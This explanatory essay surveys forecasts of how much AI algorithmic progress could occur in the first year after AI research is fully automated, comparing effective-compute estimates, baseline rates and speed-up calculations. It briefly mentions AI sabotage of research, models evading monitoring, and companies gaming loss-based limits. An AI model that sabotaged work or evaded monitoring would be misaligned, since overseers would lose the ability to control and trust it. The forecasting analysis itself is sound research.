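# How much algorithmic progress could follow in the first year after AI research is fully automated

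## What exactly is being forecast, and in what units?

Researchers and engineers at AI companies invent training methods, run experiments and build new models. AI systems already do part of this research and development (R&D), and some forecasters expect them to do all of it within a few years. A company could then copy its automated researchers, run them at many times human speed, and upgrade them with their own discoveries. Several forecasters have tried to estimate how far AI would advance in the first year after that.

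Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given one of the more specific answers. His median, which he discusses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of a million. Half of his probability lies between his 25th percentile of 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 300) and his 75th percentile of 12 (a factor of a trillion).

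Roughly speaking, these numbers are forecasts of how much the effective compute behind a company's best AI will grow in the twelve months after AI takes over all the research there, if the company then goes as fast as it can. The size of the forecast growth depends on what "effective compute" means, on what counts as all the research, and on several conditions that are easy to leave out when quoting the headline figure.

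### Effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. This is the compute a company would need to match the model's performance if nobody had improved the methods.

Suppose a company trains a new model with 3 times the compute of its last one. Its researchers have also found methods that need only a quarter of the compute to reach any given level of performance, which makes the software 4 times as efficient. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one. In orders of magnitude, the two gains add up to 1.08, with 0.48 from the extra compute and 0.60 from the software.

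In this example, the factor of 3 is hardware growth and the factor of 4 is algorithmic progress, also called software progress, which covers more than algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts every source of AI progress other than additional compute. These include better training data, fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools and work through long tasks) and techniques that let a model think longer before it answers. Training efficiency, a narrower quantity, is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability.

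Effective compute can't be measured directly. To say that new methods match old ones with a quarter of the compute, forecasters need a measure of performance on which the two are equal, and different measures can give different answers. Some forecasters therefore prefer to track capability directly. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results on many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Index points have the advantage of being based on test results, but forecasts of the first year mostly use effective compute because their calculations start from how fast research makes software more efficient.

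Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude include some hardware growth. He assumes that the company's compute grows 3.5-fold over the year, or about 0.54 orders of magnitude, which leaves about 5.5 for software. His later essay for Redwood Research describes all six as software progress. The discrepancy of half an order of magnitude hardly matters next to an interquartile range of 9.5, but it would matter in a close comparison between his median and a forecast that holds compute fixed.

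### Where "full automation" begins

Greenblatt considers AI R&D at a company fully automated if removing all but 5 or 10 of the humans working on it would slow progress by less than 5%, after a little time for the company to adapt. He keeps a few people because the company might never have automated some small job that one person does easily. A test that removed everyone could then fail for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

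Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, has used a looser version, in which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary and places it on a longer scale. At *adequacy*, AIs can make at least some progress without humans. At *parity*, losing the AIs would slow research more than losing all the humans. At *supremacy*, research would go faster without the humans. Cotra's 25% threshold is somewhat beyond parity, and Greenblatt's 5% is closer to supremacy.

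Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of when it arrives. Greenblatt's dates move less: in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave a 30% chance of parity in AI R&D by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation by the same date. But even a small difference in dates can greatly change what the first year covers. Cotra expects the step from parity to supremacy to take less than a year, because AI research would already be accelerating sharply. A year counted from parity would therefore include all the acceleration that happens before a year counted from supremacy begins.

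Davidson and Houlden instead stipulate the size of the AI workforce. They point out in Forethought's paper that a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI, or with a million far better ones. Both would count as full automation, but research labour would barely grow in the first case and would grow enormously in the second. They therefore assume 30 AIs for every human researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast, which raises total research labour 900-fold.

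At a company with 1,000 researchers, that would mean 30,000 AIs doing the thinking of 900,000 people. Greenblatt's guess for the moment of full automation gives a similar total, with about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or a million human equivalents. But each of his copies is roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher in the world, while Davidson and Houlden's AIs are only as good as the company's existing staff.

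AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also uses the two factors of 30. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that a company could run as 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. Each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The definition covers the coding in AI research but not research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

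The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, puts full automation at a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. In the original scenario, this system matched the best human researcher and was 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops both multipliers. It requires the AI to do all the coding on 5% of the company's compute and, on a further 1%, to match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler test, which is met when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a form of Cotra's parity that compares AI with a stronger human team. A company could pass the test while its human researchers were still contributing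 something.

Some models never reach full automation. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the automated share of the work approaches 100% without reaching it. METR chose this as a conservative assumption. In such a model, "the first year after full automation" has no starting date, so a forecaster would have to pick a threshold such as 99%.

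Two people could agree about the whole course of events and still report quite different numbers for "the first year" if they start it at different milestones. The milestone determines how fast research is going when the year starts. AI 2027 estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress 5-fold and a superhuman AI researcher 417-fold, and Davidson and Houlden think the system they describe is probably closer to the coder. The milestone also determines which gains are included. Improvements made between the coder and the researcher count toward the first year only if it starts at the coder, and by the later milestone the AIs will have used up some of the easier discoveries.

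### The conditions attached

All of these forecasts are conditional. Greenblatt's applies to the first company to automate its research, and he assumes that the company decides to go as fast as possible and that no AI, employee or outsider sabotages the effort. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the company never pauses to let people understand what is happening, make the AI safe or assess legal risk. These are strong assumptions. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same article they urge the industry to pause or slow frontier development. The numbers are best read as estimates of what the technology would permit.

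The forecasts differ in how they treat compute. Forethought's simulation holds it constant after full automation, which Davidson and Houlden acknowledge is conservative, since companies will probably still be adding chips. Greenblatt assumes it grows 3.5-fold over the year, roughly the recent pace, and the AI Futures Project also models a growing supply. New chips raise effective compute directly, and they also let a company run more AI researchers and experiments. Holding compute constant therefore lowers a forecast of effective compute by more than the 0.54 orders of magnitude that 3.5-fold growth adds directly.

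Greenblatt's median also depends on his assumptions that full automation comes around 2029, with a training run of 10^29 FLOP, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed much by then. Davidson and Houlden use 10^28 FLOP. If automation came in 2027 instead, and compute kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the company would have about a twelfth of the compute Greenblatt assumes, so his median would need adjusting.

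Forecasts also depend on an assumption about how much of a company's algorithmic progress comes from its own research. Its models benefit from ideas from universities, open-source projects and rival firms, and automating the company's own research does not speed those up. If a company's staff produced 30% of the algorithmic progress it relied on, and AI made that part go 15 times as fast, which is Greenblatt's guess for the initial speed-up, total progress would be 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2 times as fast as before. The overall speed-up would be larger if the companies just behind the leader automated their own research at about the same time. Greenblatt responds that frontier AI companies are responsible for most algorithmic progress. He concedes that it is unclear how much the leader gains from rivals slightly behind it, and that losing this benefit could make progress substantially slower.

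### Years of progress, and doublings of software

Most people find orders of magnitude hard to interpret, so forecasters often convert them into years of AI progress at the recent pace. Greenblatt estimates that pace at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, counting hardware and software together. At that rate, six orders of magnitude equal five years of progress. Davidson and Houlden use 10-fold a year, or one order of magnitude, which makes the same gain equal to six years.

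| Greenblatt's estimate | Orders of magnitude | Factor | Years of progress at 1.2 a year | Years of progress at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.5 | about 300 | about 2 | 2.5 |
| Median | 6 | 1 million | 5 | 6 |
| 75th percentile | 12 | 1 trillion | 10 | 12 |

A "year of progress" here means the progress made in a year when compute and research staff keep growing as they have been. Five years of progress in one year is therefore the gain that five more years of such growth would have brought, which is more than five years with frozen budgets would have brought.

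Fitting five years of progress into one year requires software to improve more than five times as fast as before, because hardware supplies part of the gain in an ordinary year. By Greenblatt's figures, hardware contributes 0.54 of the usual 1.2 orders of magnitude and software about 0.66. To deliver 5.5 orders of magnitude in a year, software progress has to average about eight times its normal pace. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought attribute half of recent progress to software and hold compute fixed, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

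A forecast in years of progress also depends on the baseline pace, which has begun to rise. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Measured against a doubled pace, Greenblatt's five years would shrink to two and a half, though the gain in effective compute would be the same. Davidson and Houlden measure their speed-up against 2020 to 2024, before most of this acceleration. Their convention is safer, and "years of progress" should mean years at the pace human researchers set before AI helped them much.

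Davidson and Houlden measure "software" in equivalent parallel workers, not training efficiency. Software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They estimate that software in this sense has recently doubled about every 3 months, and training efficiency about every 6. Software doubles faster because a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model, and Davidson and Houlden judge the extra capability to be more useful than twice as many copies.

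Over a year, training efficiency rises 4-fold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, while "software" rises 16-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's figure for effective compute happens to be 1.2 orders of magnitude a year too, but it includes hardware and does not count workers. Mistaking a gain in Davidson and Houlden's software for a gain in training efficiency doubles the orders of magnitude, so a gain of three would be read as six. The AI Futures Project objects to the unit itself and considers parallel workers a much less natural measure than the quality of an AI's research taste. The conversion depends on a judgement about how many extra copies a smarter model is worth, and Davidson and Houlden call their assumptions about this speculative.

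## How fast is algorithmic progress before AI takes over the research?

Forecasters estimate progress in the first year by taking the pace at which human researchers have been improving AI software and speeding it up. Because the gains compound, the result depends heavily on the starting pace. If training efficiency normally improves b-fold a year, and research runs s times as fast for a year, efficiency improves by a factor of b^s, which is s × log₁₀(b) orders of magnitude. A tenfold speed-up therefore gives about 5 orders of magnitude if the normal pace is 3-fold a year, and about 18 if it is 60-fold.

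Researchers have published both of these rates. Greenblatt's baseline of 0.66 orders of magnitude of software progress a year (about 4.6-fold) is much closer to the lower rate.

### Three ways to measure the pace

The simplest method is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, training a model to match it took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, researchers pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those records. Each line usually rests on a handful of models, so the slopes are noisy. For example, Epoch AI's survey of the evidence found a slope that implied a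 gain of 30,000-fold a year.

A second method uses all the models at once. Ho and colleagues of Epoch AI (2024) collected data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with compute, adding a software factor that grows exponentially with time. In the best fit, the compute required for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The method's weakness is that it assumes software quality depends only on the date, so that every lab has equally good methods at any moment. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as 9 times slower.

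The third method uses prices. In *Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues tracked the price of using an open model of a given quality. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. That is close to the 8-month halving from Ho and colleagues, but Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and colleagues estimated the cost of training a model, while prices reflect the cost of running one. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen mostly because companies train small models to imitate large ones, so the two rates match largely by coincidence.

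The estimates of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's survey range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Epoch AI's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the published estimates, this guess is meant to account fully for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training on text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this difference corresponds to a lower rate, 2- to 5-fold a year.

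### Catching up is easier than leading

The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper applies the first method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It estimates a separate slope for each capability level. The average slope, weighted by judgement, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60-fold, while the median is only 16-fold. For the following year the paper forecasts about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so it does not treat 60-fold as a best guess.

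All of these slopes measure catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing model's capability falls. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise what the largest training runs can achieve. The two rates would be equal if every improvement cut the required compute by the same factor at every scale and nobody could learn from a stronger model.

Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. Followers also know which methods have worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls these advantages "drafting" and estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they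 had nobody to follow. A company can also tune a model to score well on a known benchmark without making it equally good at real work.

If the company that automates its research already leads the field, it has no stronger model to copy. It can distil its best models into smaller ones, which would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips. But distillation does not directly make its best model more capable, so the 60-fold rate is the wrong one to scale up when forecasting frontier capabilities.

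### Gains that grow with scale

Even 3-fold a year may be too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual innovations behind that improvement, but the ones they found at small scale accounted for far less than the full amount.

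They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model to see how much it contributed. Working with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, they changed the activation function, normalisation, optimiser and other parts one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than 2-fold. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, they cut it by 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so some improvements partly duplicated others. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into pieces for the model) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece) brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of 290-fold.

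Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the two curves gives a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundred-fold at 2023 levels. By contrast, a Transformer without most of the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

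The gap widens because the Transformer's loss, a measure of prediction error, falls faster as compute increases. Suppose loss falls as C^(−α) for the LSTM and as C^(−β) for the Transformer, where C is compute and β is larger than α. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs a multiple of C that grows as C^(β/α − 1). The Transformer's advantage therefore increases whenever developers scale up compute, even without new ideas.

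A second innovation whose value grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between larger models and more data. Developers who followed guidance from 2020 put too little compute into data, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and data should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been 20-fold.

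The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

If compute stopped growing, the 63% would disappear at once, and only new discoveries could improve efficiency. Fixed compute could also lower the returns to further research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. A leap in algorithms after full automation would then raise capability slowly, as the company accumulated chips. In Greenblatt's scenario, compute keeps growing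 at its old pace, 3.5-fold over the year, while research goes many times faster. Any part of the baseline that comes from scaling up would therefore not speed up with the rest.

There are reasons to doubt the strong version of this argument. Gundlach and colleagues used less than 10^17 FLOP in their LSTM experiments, then extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to models trained with about 10^22. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their study also stops in 2023 and includes neither reinforcement learning nor experiments on data. If automated researchers found another architecture that was as large an improvement as the Transformer, a company already training at enormous scale would get most of the benefit immediately.

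Evidence from 2026 also suggests that the frontier can advance without much larger training runs. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has come to dominate gains in capability. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. These runs are about a thousand times smaller than the 10^29 FLOP that Greenblatt assumes for around 2029. Three years of 3.5-fold annual growth would make them only 43 times larger.

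### What the gains consist of

Byrnes sorts the improvements since 2018 into five kinds. He has no experience training language models and offers the breakdown tentatively, but it helps identify the parts of the baseline that automated researchers could accelerate.

- **Core learning algorithms**, such as architectures and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes thinks these have yielded less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
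- **Methods for handling long texts.** Early Transformers ran out of memory on long inputs. Byrnes considers the fixes very important but does not know how to express them as a gain in efficiency.
- **Optimisations for particular hardware**, such as code that keeps more of each chip busy. These can be worth a lot when the starting point is crude, but they run into a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
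- **Better data**, including material that companies buy from human experts, text that AI models generate, and distillation.
- **New abilities** that efficiency does not capture well, among them long reasoning, the use of tools, and training on human feedback.

Byrnes uses this list to question a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress runs at about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone who counts the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes a good deal of this double counting.

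As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it and cost $73. He roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Progress has been faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold gain in roughly two years. None of the gain can have come from scaling up, because the hardware is fixed. But the contestants started with an unpolished program and only had to reach a fixed, modest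 target, and Byrnes expects large one-off gains under those conditions.

Epoch AI gives data even more weight than Byrnes does, and thinks it explains the past year's progress better than scale does, as training compute grew little in that time. This complicates the forecast because automation would speed up some data work more than the rest. Automated researchers could filter data and design synthetic datasets much faster than people, but generating the text takes compute, and a company cannot buy human expertise faster just by running more AIs.

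### What the baseline does to the forecast

The table applies a tenfold speed-up for a full year to each of these rates.

| Baseline | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude in a normal year | Orders of magnitude at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithms only | 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 0.48 | 4.8 |
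| Greenblatt | 4.6-fold | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 | 10 |
| MIRI, median slope for catching up | 16-fold | 1.2 | 12 |
| MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 60-fold | 1.8 | 18 |

The bottom two rows measure catch-up, and the top row leaves out most of what companies do to improve their models. A reasonable range for progress at the frontier is perhaps 2- to 10-fold a year, with Greenblatt's figure near the middle. Even if everyone agreed on the speed-up, estimates of the first year's progress would still range from 3 to 10 orders of magnitude.

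Estimates based on data up to 2023 may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR more recently found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but this is harder to use because METR attributes most of the increase to help from AI. A forecaster who includes that help in the baseline would count it twice by also including it in the speed-up from automation.

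### Can one number measure capability?

Measuring all these rates requires a common scale for old and new models. A single test can't provide one for long, because models soon approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but that scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, it does this with item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they took different tests.

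In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, a language model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki's paper for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports that loss on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. He thinks loss stays informative when benchmarks no longer are, since new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

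Pachocki acknowledges that losses are hard to compare across companies because companies use different data, and that loss misses whatever happens after pretraining. Kaplan's reply in December shows how much loss can miss, by publishing Anthropic's losses alongside scores on the company's version of the Epoch index. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reported, with losses comparable only within one company.

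| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their losses look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the index, how much AI is accelerating research, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

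The baseline rate of progress depends on whether it is measured by loss or by the index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The index rose steeply over the same period. METR calculated that in 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, with no comparable acceleration in the index. Pachocki attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation.

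Another problem with measuring progress by loss is that text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. To convert loss into effective compute, a forecaster has to assume a value for the floor, and the result depends more on that assumption as the model gets closer to it.

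The index avoids the floor but depends on its tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that its AI completes with 80% reliability. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict.

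## How much faster would research go once AI does all of it?

Greenblatt expects algorithmic progress just after full automation to be about 15 times as fast as it was under human researchers. His median estimate for the first year implies an average pace just over half that. He supports the figure of 15 with a short calculation that compares the AIs' research labour with that of the people they replace, then converts the ratio into a speed-up.

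### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt assumes that the company uses a sixth of its computing power to run AI researchers, and that they do as much work as about a million people, each roughly as good as the best research scientists and engineers. About 15,000 copies of the AI are enough for this, because each works at 60 times human speed.

The factor of 60 is the product of four guesses. The AIs work around the clock, which adds a factor of 3, and they think 5 times as fast as people. Better coordination adds a factor of 2. Varying how long the AIs think about each step, and letting a cheaper, faster model do part of the work, adds another factor of 2.

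On the human side, Greenblatt imagines a company with about 3,000 researchers. Most of them are not among the best in the world, so he counts them as the equivalent of 600 who are. The AIs then outnumber the humans 25 to 1, and the rest is arithmetic:

- Research labour grows by a factor of (15,000 / 600)^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350.
- Progress speeds up by a factor of 350^0.5 ≈ 19.

The exponent of 0.55 is a penalty for working in parallel. With it, doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful labour by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Large groups duplicate discoveries and spend time on coordination. Researchers also can't design some experiments until they have seen the results of earlier ones. The penalty reduces a 25-fold advantage in numbers to a 5.9-fold advantage in labour.

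Speed carries no such penalty in the formula, because a researcher who works twice as fast gets through the same sequence of ideas in half the time, with nobody extra to coordinate. Of the 350-fold increase in labour, a factor of 60 comes from speed and 5.9 from numbers and quality together. Doubling the AIs' speed would raise the pace of progress 1.41-fold, compared with 1.21-fold for doubling their number. This assumes that experiments can keep up, but faster thinking doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

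The square root in the second line accounts for the limited supply of computing power for experiments. Greenblatt uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If labour grows 350-fold and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √350. He thinks the exponents are currently closer to 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute, but that labour will count for less as the company adds more of it.

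Greenblatt expects AI researchers to run on computing power that now serves customers, rather than on what experiments need. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he guessed that OpenAI uses about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. After automation, he imagines a fifth going to AI workers, three fifths to experiments and a fifth to training, with almost none left for customers.

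The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter.

| Assumption | Growth in research labour | Speed-up in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 350 | 19 |
| Harsher penalty for parallel work (0.4 instead of 0.55) | 220 | 15 |
| 45,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 215 | 15 |
| AIs only as good as the company's average researcher | 145 | 12 |
| One top researcher worth 30 average ones, not 5 | 940 | 31 |
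| Exponent of 0.4 on labour | 350 | 10 |
| Exponent of 0.6 on labour | 350 | 34 |

The much-debated penalty for parallel work has little effect on the result. Greenblatt regards 0.4 as about the harshest value anyone has proposed, and using it lowers the result only from 19 to 15. The exponent on labour matters much more, since changing it by 0.1 almost halves or doubles the result. That exponent depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

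The speedup also depends on how good the AIs are, which the formula accounts for only crudely. Greenblatt counts a top researcher as five average ones, then applies the penalty for parallel work as if the company had hired five people. But one excellent researcher doesn't have to coordinate with four others, and may think of experiments that five average ones wouldn't have tried.

Greenblatt also concedes that the first AIs able to do all the research may need a lot of computing power for each task, so the company might begin with fewer and slower copies. He expects the computing power needed per task to fall fast enough for this stage to be short.

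### Estimates from surveys and lists of gains

In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume a somewhat weaker workforce of 30 AIs per human researcher, each 30 times as fast as the person it replaces. They compare several methods to estimate the resulting speed-up.

In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much a fully automated research workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so they convert that mean into a 10-fold speed-up of software progress.

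The same researchers also estimated the gains from separate sources, such as having fewer bugs or running experiments at a smaller scale. Their answers implied a 14-fold speed-up of total progress, or 28-fold for software. People may forget some gains when they estimate the total directly, and may count some twice when they estimate each source separately. For example, a company that cancels a bad experiment saves nothing more by having fewer bugs in it. With only five respondents, it is hard to tell which error is larger.

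Another estimate starts from the AI 2027 team's interviews with AI researchers, who thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With 900 times as much labour sharing the same chips, each worker would have 1/900 of the compute. If every tenfold cut in compute reduced productivity by 40%, a 900-fold cut would leave each worker about 22% as productive as before. The whole workforce would still get about 200 times as much done, before any penalty for parallel work. The published estimate, which includes some further assumptions, is a 21-fold speed-up. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from researchers' answers about a tenfold cut to a 900-fold cut.

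AI 2027's forecast also went through ways abundant AI labour could make better use of limited compute. A company could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, design them better and waste less compute. This method produced the 5-fold speed-up for a superhuman coder and the 417-fold speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher. The two systems are similar in speed and number, so most of the gap between them comes from research taste.

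The 417 is 28 times Greenblatt's 15, and the two are hard to reconcile because they describe similar systems. Greenblatt's AIs are close to the best human researchers, so they resemble AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher. His formula counts better researchers as additional labour, and the square root then reduces the effect of that labour. In AI 2027's list, better judgement makes each experiment more valuable, so a fixed supply of compute restricts progress much less.

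Davidson and Houlden's last figure comes from the economic model behind their own simulation. They use an exponent of 0.6 for parallel work and 0.5 for labour. With 30 times as many researchers, progress speeds up by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. With researchers 30 times as fast, it speeds up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives a total speed-up of 15.

This matches Greenblatt's median, but the agreement is weak evidence for 15 because his calculation has the same form and nearly the same exponents, and he acknowledges borrowing heavily from Davidson's work. The surveys are more independent, but they too are researchers' guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

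Apart from the 417, these estimates run from 5 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8 that is lower than every estimate except the 5 for a superhuman coder. They deliberately estimate on the low side because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier discoveries by the time research is fully automated.

Their distribution gives each doubling the same probability, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Greenblatt's figure of 15 falls at about the 73rd percentile. If the initial speed-up is twice as large, everything that follows in their forecast happens twice as fast.

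### A company with fewer and slower researchers

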